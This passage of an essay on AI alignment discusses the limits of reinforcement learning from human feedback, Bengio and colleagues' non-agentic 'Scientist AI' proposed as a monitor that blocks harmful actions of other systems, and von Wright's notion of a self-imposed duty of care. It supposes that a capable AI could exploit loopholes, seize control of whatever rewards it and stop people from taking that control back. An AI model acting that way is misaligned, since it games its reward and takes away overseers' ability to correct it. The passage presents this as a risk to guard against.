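Their influence is far from complete. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a system's answers, and developers adjust the system towards the answers those people prefer. Salib and Goldstein doubt that this will work well for systems more capable than the people judging them. For example, nobody can reliably tell whether a million lines of very complicated code are safe. Bengio and colleagues add that instructions leave gaps, much as laws leave loopholes, and that a more capable system will be better at finding them. It may also seize control of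 whatever rewards it and then stop people from taking that control back.

Bengio and colleagues therefore propose to build a system that has no goals in the world. Their "Scientist AI" would explain what it observes and estimate how likely events are. It could help researchers choose experiments and check the actions other AI systems plan. If it estimated that an action was too likely to cause harm, people could have that action blocked automatically.

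A system of this kind would have nothing to gain by harming people, however capable it became. But somebody could ask it how to achieve a goal, follow its advice, tell it what happened and ask again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this would turn the system into an agent. If the person using it wanted to rule everyone else, people would again face a human superman, now advised by a highly capable AI.

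If developers do build agents, they might instead try to make them care about people for their own sake. In von Wright's terms, such an agent would have a self-imposed duty to spare people. He denied that a superman could feel the necessary love, but whether an AI could feel it depends on what training can produce. Developers can investigate this while they can still correct the system, but they need to know how it will behave when they no longer can.
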